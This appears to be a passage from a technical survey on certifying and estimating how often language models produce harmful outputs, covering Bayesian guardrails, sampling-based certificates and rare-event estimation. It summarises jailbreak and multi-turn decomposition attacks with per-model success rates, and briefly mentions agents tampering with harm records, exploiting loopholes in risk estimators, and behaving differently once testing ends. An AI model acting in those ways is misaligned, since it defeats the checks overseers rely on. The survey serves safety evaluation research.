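Lowering the cut-off can only add theories to the set, so the bound never falls. To give 95% confidence whichever theory is true, the cut-off has to be just under $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. The backup theory then stays in the set until the sixth quiet week, when its weight drops to 0.003. If nobody uses the files, the guardrail has delayed a harmless deletion by six weeks. If the files are the only backup, the guardrail allows the deletion only after six quiet weeks in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which is within the 5%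 limit.

A guardrail that averages the three predictions by posterior weight is less cautious. After one quiet week its estimate is 7.4%, so it allows the deletion. If the files are the only backup, there is a 50% chance of a quiet first week, and the deletion is then 90% likely to do harm.

The cautious guardrail can also permanently block an acceptable action. One busy week rules out the theory that nobody uses the files. The other two theories predict the same observations, so their weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however long the agent waits. The bound stays at 0.9 even if the true risk is 0.05. Bengio and colleagues list this over-caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

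A version without a cut-off also holds when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. It also requires all the theories to predict different observations, which rules out the example above. An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

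### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten random yes/no features. A hidden list of ten binary digits determined which features added to an option's average reward, and each observed reward also included random noise. The agent considered $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ theories, one for each possible list, and gave them equal prior weight. With so few theories, the posterior could be computed exactly.

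If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best option in a typical episode, so the options with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 actions and ended early if the guardrail rejected every option.

Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rarely rejected an action when the cut-off $\alpha$ was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The version for independent data was about as conservative as this one with a very low cut-off.

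For comparison, one guardrail used the true theory, which a real system would not know. It allowed almost no explosions when the limit on the probability of harm was low, but many when the limit was 10% per action. A 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The guarantee also requires a very small cut-off because there are so many theories. Each has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires a cut-off below about 0.00005, and any cut-off above 0.001 guarantees nothing. In a separate test where the agent chose options at random, bounds with larger cut-offs held much more often than the theorem promised. But for options with a true harm probability of 0.5, large cut-offs usually gave a bound that was too low, so the good overall record came from the less dangerous options. The ranking rule may partly explain the low bounds, because all 1,024 theories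 are tied before any data arrive, and a cut-off of 0.1 keeps only ten of them, chosen arbitrarily.

### When the true theory is missing or has little weight

In the bandit, the list of theories includes the true one by construction. Outside a simulation it may not, and then the theorem gives no bound. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. The posterior never settles, and each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. With independent data and a better list, the posterior can concentrate on the theories whose predictions of the observed data are closest to the truth, but those theories can still be badly wrong about harm.

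A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it divides the prior weight among more theories. One natural choice is to include every theory that a computer program can express and halve the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. If the true theory's program is 1,000 bits long, its prior weight is about $10^{-301}$, and 95% confidence requires a cut-off of about $5 \times 10^{-303}$. To exclude a dangerous rival of the same length, the data would have to be more than $10^{302}$ times as probable under the true theory as under the rival. Large datasets can provide that much evidence, but only against rivals that predict different observations.

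The operator must also estimate a lower bound on the true theory's prior weight to choose the cut-off. If the operator assumes a bound of 0.01 and sets $\alpha = 0.0005$ for 95% confidence, but the true theory's weight is 0.001, the guaranteed confidence is only 50%.

### Harm that the data do not record

The theories also have to define harm correctly. Suppose one theory correctly predicts when harm occurs, and a second predicts when the system records harm but is otherwise identical. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If the recording fails, for instance because an agent has tampered with it, the correct theory loses weight to the second. Bengio and colleagues point out that a low enough cut-off will very probably keep both theories until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

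This still requires somebody to put the correct definition on the list. The proposal allows a safety rule to be written in ordinary language, with the posterior spread over its possible meanings, but the paper also leaves open the problem of turning such a rule into probabilities.

### What an approximate posterior does to the bound

A realistic list of theories is far too long for an exact calculation, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior and to search for the most cautious plausible theory. Both steps can make the bound too low. Because the bound is a maximum over theories, a search that misses some of them returns either the same value or a lower one.

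Variational approximation, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, is prone to this error. Suppose that, after two quiet weeks in the file example, the approximation puts all its weight on the first two theories in the correct proportions. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior is only $-\log 0.96 \approx 0.04$, so the fit looks excellent. But at a cut-off of 0.01, the reported bound falls from 0.9 to 0.05, and the guardrail allows the deletion. If the files are the only backup, the true risk is 18 times the reported bound.

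Experiments in other sciences show that such errors are common enough to matter. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021) tested methods that infer a scientific simulator's settings from its output, and found that they can produce overconfident (too narrow) posteriors. It describes this as a problem for approximate Bayesian inference in general. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that underconfidence does much less damage, and proposes measuring overconfidence by expected coverage, which is how often the reported range contains the true value. This check is useful for a guardrail but weak, because it is an average. Always missing a theory with a prior weight of 1% lowers expected coverage by at most one percentage point.

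An agent can make these errors worse. The exact bound holds for all actions at once, but an agent that tries many actions against an approximate bound will tend to find actions whose risk the bound underestimates. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about agents that learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, Bengio argues that more computing power brings such estimators closer to the true posterior, so safety could improve as AI systems grow. However, more computing power cannot add a missing theory to the prior, and convergence in the limit doesn't bound the error of any particular network.

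### Does the guarantee assume what it should prove?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note submitted to the forum LessWrong, argues that the guarantee is close to circular. To know that the bound holds, a developer has to know that the list contains a theory that is correct about everything relevant to harm. For a system that works in open-ended settings, the note argues, checking this amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem that the bound was meant to solve. (LessWrong's automated filter rejected the note under a rule against text written with language models, but readers can check the argument for themselves.)

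The charge of circularity is too strong, because including the truth on a list is easier than identifying it. In a narrow setting such as the bandit, a developer can list every possibility without knowing which is true. The objection is stronger in an open-ended setting, where only an enormous list could plausibly include the truth. The cut-off then becomes so low that the guardrail may block nearly everything.

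Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on the true theory having non-zero prior weight. They hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong. This might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything, but they have not yet derived a bound that uses partial theories. A similar objection applies to other safety proofs because, as *AI and World Models* (2026) observes, any proof of safety properties depends on a model of the world.

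### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the guardrail part of Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. The guardrail can block an action if harm is predicted under even one plausible reading of the safety rules.

In the formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead use the posterior's overall prediction of harm, which averages over theories. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. This avoids the search for a cautious theory, but it can let through actions that are very dangerous under one plausible theory, as the averaging guardrail did with the files. Bengio and colleagues suggest safety margins for approximation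 error. For example, if the limit is 1% and the estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the true posterior's value, the guardrail should block at 0.8%. Their accuracy result covers most queries but not all, and they leave adversarial queries to future work.

The main theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. The bound multiplies the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem has not yet produced a numerical ceiling. As an illustration, they multiply the chances of 10,000 independent errors, each 1% likely, to get $10^{-20000}$. They note that the theorem does not assume independence, and a single flaw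 that caused all the errors together would make the chance vastly higher.

The 2026 paper still requires one of the theories to be a correct model of the world, and supports this by noting that language, mathematics and code can express any known scientific model. It also defines danger by what the posterior predicts, so the posterior may fail to predict a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The authors say that their theorems do not settle whether this happens. They must also assume that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk.

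*CASEL* (2026), a guardrail for agents that use tools, needs no prior because it measures how often its decisions lead to harm on calibration examples. If the threshold is fixed in advance and none of 1,000 independent examples below it leads to harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3.9% with 95% confidence. The examples must come from the same distribution as the actions in deployment, and the bound covers only the average risk of the allowed actions.

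## Certificates from random sampling

A tester can get both lower and upper bounds on an unmodified model's harm probability by counting harmful outputs in a random sample. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights or token probabilities, a proposal distribution or a prior over theories. CASEL's upper bound also comes from counting, but its 3.9% from 1,000 harmless examples is looser than necessary. The exact calculation published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 gives 0.3% for the same data.

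### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent outputs and the judge labels $x$ of them harmful. For any candidate value of the harm probability $p$, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible count. The ceiling $\bar u$ is the value at which a count of $x$ or fewer becomes improbable, and the floor $\underline u$ is the value at which a count of $x$ or more does. For confidence $1-\alpha$, Nazeri and colleagues state the two conditions as

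$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\bar u^{\,k}(1-\bar u)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\underline u^{\,k}(1-\underline u)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

If the true $p$ lies above $\bar u$, the chance of a count as low as the one observed was less than $\alpha/2$. The ceiling therefore fails in at most a fraction $\alpha/2$ of repetitions, and the same is true of the floor. A tester who needs only a ceiling can give it the whole error allowance by replacing $\alpha/2$ with $\alpha$.

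When no output is harmful, the floor is zero (a case in which the tree search of Nazeri and colleagues can still prove a positive one) and the one-sided ceiling has a simple form:

$$(1-\bar u)^n = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar u = 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

At 95% confidence this is about $3/n$. With no harm in 520 trials, the one-sided ceiling is $1 - 0.05^{1/520} \approx 0.0057$. The two-sided interval for the same data has a ceiling of 0.0071. Lower ceilings need proportionally more trials:

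| One-sided 95% ceiling | Trials needed if none is harmful | Trials needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

No other analysis of the same counts can avoid this limit. If $p$ is $10^{-6}$, a million trials will show no hazardous behaviour 37% of the time, so that result cannot rule out this value of $p$ at 95% confidence. Estimating smaller probabilities requires extrapolating beyond the sample, and such estimates don't carry the same guarantee.

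The usual textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, fails when a test finds no harmful outputs, which is where safety testers need it. Its width is then zero, so even a single clean trial would put the upper bound at zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as guaranteed to reach its stated confidence but conservative, meaning that it covers the true rate somewhat more often than required.

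The figure of 520 trials matches the size of AdvBench, but a benchmark is a fixed list, not a random sample of requests. The zero-count formula still holds for the list. If request $i$ has harm probability $p_i$ and the model answers each request once, the chance of a clean run is $\prod_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most $(1-\bar p)^{520}$, where $\bar p$ is the average harm probability over the list. A clean run therefore certifies that this average is at most 0.0057. The bound extends to a larger population of requests only if the 520 were drawn at random from it.

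### Certificates for biased answers

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds the framework LLMCert-B around this interval. LLMCert-B starts from a set of prompts that differ only in the gender or race of the person they mention. In each trial, it draws a random prefix, puts it in front of every prompt, collects the model's answers and uses a bias detector to check whether they treat the groups differently. Each certificate is based on 50 trials and holds at 95% confidence.

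The prefixes come from one of three distributions. The first produces random sequences of tokens. The second mixes instructions from several known jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety training) and occasionally swaps a token. The third adds noise to the model's internal numerical representation of a jailbreak, which is possible only with open models.

The paper reports the probability of unbiased answers, so its bounds have to be subtracted from 1 to give bounds on bias. These are averages over 250 certificates, one for each prompt set about a profession:

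| Model | Floor and ceiling, random tokens | Floor and ceiling, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 to 0.08 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 to 0.08 | 0.17 to 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.08 |

The lowest ceilings reflect the sample size more than the models. Fifty trials with no biased answers give a two-sided ceiling of 0.071, so no model could have scored better than that, however unbiased it was. The floors are more informative. On the same prompt sets, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time without a prefix and 99.9% with the main jailbreak unmodified, but random variations on that jailbreak produced an average floor of 4% on bias.

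### Certificates for whole conversations

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify the probability that a conversation of this kind succeeds. Their framework, C3LLM, works as follows:

1. It takes a harmful goal from the HarmBench benchmark and has language models write related but milder questions, 100 for each goal.
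2. It links questions with similar meanings, which turns the set into a graph.
3. It draws a conversation of five different questions at random and puts them to the model one after another.
4. GPT-4o, acting as judge, decides whether any of the answers gives away the harmful goal.

Each certificate is based on fifty conversations, drawn in one of four ways. The first method picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak in front of each with probability 0.2. The second follows links in the graph freely, and the third follows them so as to end close to the harmful goal. The fourth adapts to the model by favouring questions nearer the goal after the model answers and further from it after the model refuses.

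The main experiments cover 28 goals in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. This table gives the median floor and ceiling for whichever of the four distributions produced the highest bounds:

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 to 0.49 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
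| gpt-oss-120b | 0.10 to 0.34 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.001 to 0.11 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Nova Premier | 0.01 to 0.17 | 0.001 to 0.11 |

In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Wang and colleagues report a lower bound of 70% for the worst model. That is strong evidence of a problem, since it means that more than two in three random conversations about a typical cybercrime goal succeeded. The upper bounds are much weaker evidence of safety. The lowest median upper bound in the main results is 0.071, for Nova Premier on two of the cybercrime distributions, and this is again the lowest value that 50 trials with no successes can give. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova's low rates largely to built-in guardrails, so its certificate applies to the service with those guardrails in place.

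They chose 50 conversations as a compromise between cost and precision, and report that the intervals stabilise at about that size. The intervals are still wide, however. If half the conversations succeed, the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.64 with 50 conversations, and would run from 0.47 to 0.53 with 1,000.

### How Lumos computes its bounds

Lumos is a programming language for writing such tests. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) use it to re-create the specifications of LLMCert-B and C3LLM and to write new ones. A Lumos program describes how to draw a random scenario, present it to the model and judge the result. Lumos then repeats the draw and computes the bounds. These bounds, too, are on the probability of good behaviour, and Lumos computes them in two ways.

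Lumos tests models that interpret driving scenes and reports Clopper–Pearson intervals, with a stated 200 samples per test. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road in heavy rain, Qwen2-VL answered wrongly with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97. In clear weather the range was 0.12 to 0.22. (The paper gives the clear-weather accuracy as 83.2%, which 200 yes-or-no results cannot produce, so that test probably used a different sample size.) The correct answer was always "yes", so the lower bound of 0.90 measures how often the model rejected a safe turn, which is excessive caution, although the abstract calls these answers unsafe.

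The privacy tests do something more ambitious. They combine random sampling of prompts with BEAVER, the search that brackets the harm probability of a single prompt by adding up harmless and harmful answers. Each test takes an unfinished passage from the Enron email collection, puts 50 random jailbreak prefixes in front of it and has BEAVER compute a certain floor and ceiling for each resulting prompt. Lumos averages the 50 floors and the 50 ceilings, and then widens the range on each side by a margin that allows for sampling error. Clopper–Pearson handles only yes-or-no results, so the margin comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which works for any quantity between 0 and 1:

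$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the 50 values, and $\delta$ is 0.025 for each side. Even if all 50 values are identical, so that $V = 0$, the second term is 0.2087. This number explains most of the results, restated here as probabilities that the model reveals an email address:

| Model | Number of passages | Floor | Ceiling |
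|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7 | 0 | 0.21 to 0.46 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 0.32 to 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 0.05 to 0.44 | 0.96 to 1 |

With 50 samples, the upper bound cannot be lower than 0.21, even if BEAVER proves every prompt perfectly safe, and the lower bound cannot be higher than 0.79. The wide gaps between the bounds for Llama come from the sampling margins and from probability that BEAVER left unresolved. For one passage, the bounds are 0.05 and 0.96. The two margins account for at least 0.42 of that gap, and unresolved probability accounts for at most 0.49. With 500 samples, the fixed part of each margin would shrink to 0.02, but more samples would not reduce the unresolved probability.

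The headline result, that Qwen3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses, is the average of the ten floors. That average comes entirely from three passages with floors of 0.79. The matching average ceiling is 48%. The average floor is exactly the same in the tests without jailbreaks, so the bounds do not show that the jailbreaks made Qwen leak more.

Chaudhary and colleagues also ran the simpler test, with one sampled answer per prompt and a Clopper–Pearson interval. This gave a leak probability between 0.01 and 0.06 for both models, which for Qwen is far below the floor of 0.24. They explain that this test covers only the default decoding settings, whereas BEAVER covers everything the model could generate. That difference can hardly fully explain the results for the three passages where BEAVER assigns nearly all the probability to leaks, because default settings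 usually favour a model's most likely answers. The two tests may also have labelled leaks differently.

### What a certificate is relative to

The three frameworks certify averages over distributions that their designers chose. Chaudhary and colleagues describe LLMCert-B's specifications as covering average-case behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users or attackers write prompts like the sampled ones, so neither a floor of 70% nor a ceiling of 7% bounds the share of real attacks that succeed.

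An upper bound for the tested distribution also gives a bound for a new distribution if the two are similar enough. If the bound is $u$ and no prompt becomes more than $M$ times as common, the harm probability under the new distribution is at most $M \times u$, by the same argument that limits importance weights. For example, if a kind of request grows from 0.1% of traffic to 1% and nothing else becomes more common, $M$ is 10 and a bound of 0.0057 becomes 0.057. If the new distribution includes prompts that the tested one never produces, $M$ is infinite and this method gives no bound. This applies to C3LLM, whose conversations have five questions. The bounds for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude generally rose when Wang and colleagues made the conversations longer, so a bound for five questions can't be used for nine.

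An attacker who searches is the extreme case, because they can put all the weight on one prompt. From 100 questions, C3LLM can form about 9 billion ordered sequences of five. A ceiling of 0.071 on the random-question distribution still allows about 640 million of them to succeed every time. C3LLM's adaptive distribution reacts to refusals, but it follows one fixed rule over a fixed set of questions, so its ceiling covers only an attacker who follows that rule.

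### A judge that misses a tenth of the harm

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and flags none of the 520 in a test. The upper bound of 0.0057 then applies to the rate of flagged outputs, and the bound on the rate of harmful outputs is $0.0057/0.9 \approx 0.0064$. Certifying a harmful-output rate below $10^{-6}$ would take 3.3 million trials with no flags instead of 3 million.

That correction is small because it treats the 90% as known, but in practice the tester has to measure it. If the judge caught 27 of 30 harmful outputs in a labelled set, its true detection rate could be as low as 0.73. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow each of the two bounds a 2.5% chance of error, which gives a ceiling of $0.0071/0.73 \approx 0.0096$. If the judge caught 270 of 300 instead, the ceiling would be 0.0082. Uncertainty about the judge can therefore raise the ceiling by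 more than its known misses do. The labelled outputs also have to resemble those the target model would produce.

False alarms cause the opposite difficulty. If the judge flags one harmless output in 1,000, a perfectly safe model still has a flagged rate of 0.001, and no number of trials will bring the uncorrected ceiling below that. With detection rate $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the flagged rate $q$ is

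$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this kind of correction to test whether a failure rate is below a threshold. They estimate both rates from a small human-labelled set, apply the judge to a much larger one, and adjust the pass mark for the uncertainty in the estimates. The published certificates do not make this adjustment. LLMCert-B's detector for the profession prompts agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases, and errors at that rate could easily invalidate a ceiling of 7%.

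### What breaks the confidence level

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure, and holds only if the tester follows it. (How much a clean result should change anyone's belief is a separate question.) The most common mistake is counting dependent samples as independent. Suppose the 520 trials were ten answers to each of 52 requests, and the answers to any one request were always all harmful or all harmless. There would then be only 52 independent results, and the ceiling would be 0.056 instead of 0.0057. The tester can safely treat each request as a single trial and count it as harmful if any of its answers is harmful. Another option is to average the answers to each request and apply a Bernstein margin, as Lumos does with BEAVER's bounds. Software can also make trials dependent, through a cached answer or a judge that retains information from earlier cases, so Lumos requires the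 judge and other tools to start afresh for every trial.

A tester can also spoil the guarantee by stopping when the result looks good. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval as samples accumulated, and its bounds jumped abruptly as harmful outputs appeared. Anyone who dislikes a jump can keep sampling until the ceiling comes down again. Say the goal is a ceiling of 1%, which takes 299 clean trials. After a failure the tester continues to 473 trials in the hope of no more than one harmful output, then to 628 with two and 773 with three. If the true rate is just above 1%, the chance of a false certificate grows with each look:

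| Looks at the data | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 10.7% |

With unlimited looks, the ceiling eventually falls below the true rate with probability 1. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance. A tester who wants up to four looks can allow a 1.25% chance of error at each, which raises the first target from 299 clean trials to 437.

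A tester can also check the results as often as they like by keeping a score. The score starts at 1, and the tester multiplies it by $0.998/0.99$ after each harmless output and by $0.2$ after each harmful one. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score does not rise on average, and by the share-price argument behind the Bayesian guardrail it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop and certify a ceiling of 1% as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 373 trials if every output is harmless, and each harmful output adds about 200 more.

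Testing many things at once has a similar effect. If a developer certifies 20 categories of harm separately at 95% confidence, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one ceiling is wrong can be as high as 64%. C3LLM's main experiments produced 1,632 intervals (68 goals, four distributions and six models), and up to 82 of them could be expected to miss the true value. In Lumos, each of the ten floors behind the 24% figure has 97.5% confidence, which guarantees only 75% confidence that all ten hold. The stated 95% confidence for their average therefore needs a further argument.

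The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error by the number of tests. The number of clean trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so twenty categories need exactly twice as many trials each as a single category would. The correction also applies when a test is used to choose the best of several candidates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) generates many candidate prompts for a safety filter, computes a Clopper–Pearson ceiling on the share of attacks that each one misses, and corrects for the number of candidates. The chosen filter's ceiling then holds even though it was chosen for its results, provided that the candidates come from separate data. With 100 candidates, certifying a miss rate of at most 1% takes 757 attacks without a miss instead of 299.

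Finally, a certificate expires when the model changes. Lumos requires the tools it calls to behave identically throughout a test, and the model must too. If a provider updates the model partway through, the trials sample a mixture of the old and new versions. Testers can avoid this by fixing the version, but they need new samples after an update, because even a small change to the weights could affect rare outputs in ways the old samples cannot reveal. Repeated certification is also a form of multiple testing, so a developer who certifies twelve monthly versions and wants 95% confidence that all twelve ceilings hold needs about 1.8 times as many clean trials for each.

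## Estimating and forecasting very rare harmful outputs

Certifying that the probability of harm is below $10^{-6}$ by counting harmful answers takes about three million answers, none of them harmful. Certifying that it is below $10^{-9}$ takes about three billion. Several research groups have tried to measure such small probabilities with far fewer samples, using methods that produce estimates, which can be too high or too low, instead of guaranteed bounds.

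### Random inputs and one forbidden token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a version of the problem simple enough that estimates can be checked. A small language model is given a random input and always outputs its most likely next token, so the input is the only source of randomness. The task is to estimate the probability that the model outputs one particular token, which stands in for a harmful behaviour.

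They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code, and models with one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, which is too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under direct sampling.

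They compared two families of methods. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the target token and reweights them. One version chooses each input token separately, favouring those that raise the target's logit (the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability). Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

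Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates their distribution into the tail, without searching for triggering inputs. The better of the two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. If the two are independent, any first part can be combined with any remainder, so 65,536 recorded activations yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD's estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target.

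Importance sampling did better at all three model sizes. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat q$ of a true probability $q$ by the loss

$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1$$

which is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk, 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for always guessing the best constant.

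Wu and Hilton were still more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. One can estimate the probability of a given hash by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. A model that misbehaves only when it recognises that testing is over could pose the same difficulty. QLD's own weakness is its independence assumption. Its accuracy improved with many more samples, but levelled off below that of importance sampling.

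### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, took the same models, inputs and true probabilities and added a method called adaptive multilevel splitting. It gives each activation a score $s$, the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs the target when $s$ reaches zero. For a series of rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$, the rare probability is a product of much larger ones:

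$$q = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

The program estimates the factors one at a time:

1. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs.
2. It sets the threshold so that the top 40% pass, and discards the rest.
3. It copies survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. It moves every copy by hundreds of small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
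5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies the shares that passed.

At 40% per round, about 23 rounds reach a probability of $10^{-9}$.

The random steps require a formula for how common each activation is. No exact formula exists for a real model, so Parulekar and Liu fit a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The result is therefore an estimate for the fitted distribution, and some activations the program visits may not correspond to any text.

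The choice of tail can greatly change the estimates. In a test on twelve target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the default Student-t distribution and none with a distribution that had even heavier tails. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions, so a developer who tested the method only on inputs like those could easily miss the problem.

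### How the scoring rule changed the ranking

Wu and Hilton used a loss that is infinite when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They dealt with this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but this requires the true probabilities, which are known only in a benchmark.

Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates. Their loss is

$$B(q \mid \hat q) = \int_q^{\hat q} (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

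where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite for an estimate of zero. A further weight makes a given relative error count about equally for rare and very rare tokens. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. At $\alpha = 1.5$ a tenfold error costs about the same in either direction, and at $\alpha = 2$ the formula is the one from 2024 apart from $\varepsilon$. For every choice, a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting an honest best estimate.

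These are the average losses on the four-layer model:

| Method | 2024, with correction | 2026, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2026, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling comes first in 2024 and last in 2026, mainly because the correction had concealed its zeros. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in QLD's code, which improved its results.)

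Multilevel splitting does better than QLD when the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but QLD does better when underestimates are penalised more, because it tends to overestimate. Although that tendency is better for a safety claim, QLD's estimates are not upper bounds. At $\alpha = 2$, the loss for an overestimate in this range of probabilities is at most about 20, so QLD's average loss of 857 means that at least one estimate was more than 800 times too low.

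Multilevel splitting's lead is also less certain than the table suggests. Its loss of 28 is what it would get if every estimate were off by a factor of about 250. On the two-layer model, its loss was 51, close to QLD's 54. The true probabilities are also uncertain, since a token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest occurrences, multilevel splitting no longer led at every model size, and its advantage was mostly on the rarer remaining tokens. It is also slow, taking about 400 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with just over one second for QLD.

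### Estimating the harm probability of a single prompt

The benchmark's random inputs and single tokens are far from a chatbot's harmful answers. Angell and colleagues estimate $p(x)$ itself, the harm probability of a single prompt. Their comparison of one greedy answer with 10,000 random ones, described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, covered five open models and 313 harmful requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
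|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Finding this out took more than three million answers per model. To reduce this number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with a less safe version of the target model as the proposal distribution. To keep this version close to the target, they can mix the target's token probabilities into its own, and can also let the target take over after the opening tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to select the settings that should give the least variable estimates, then use the same proposal for every request.

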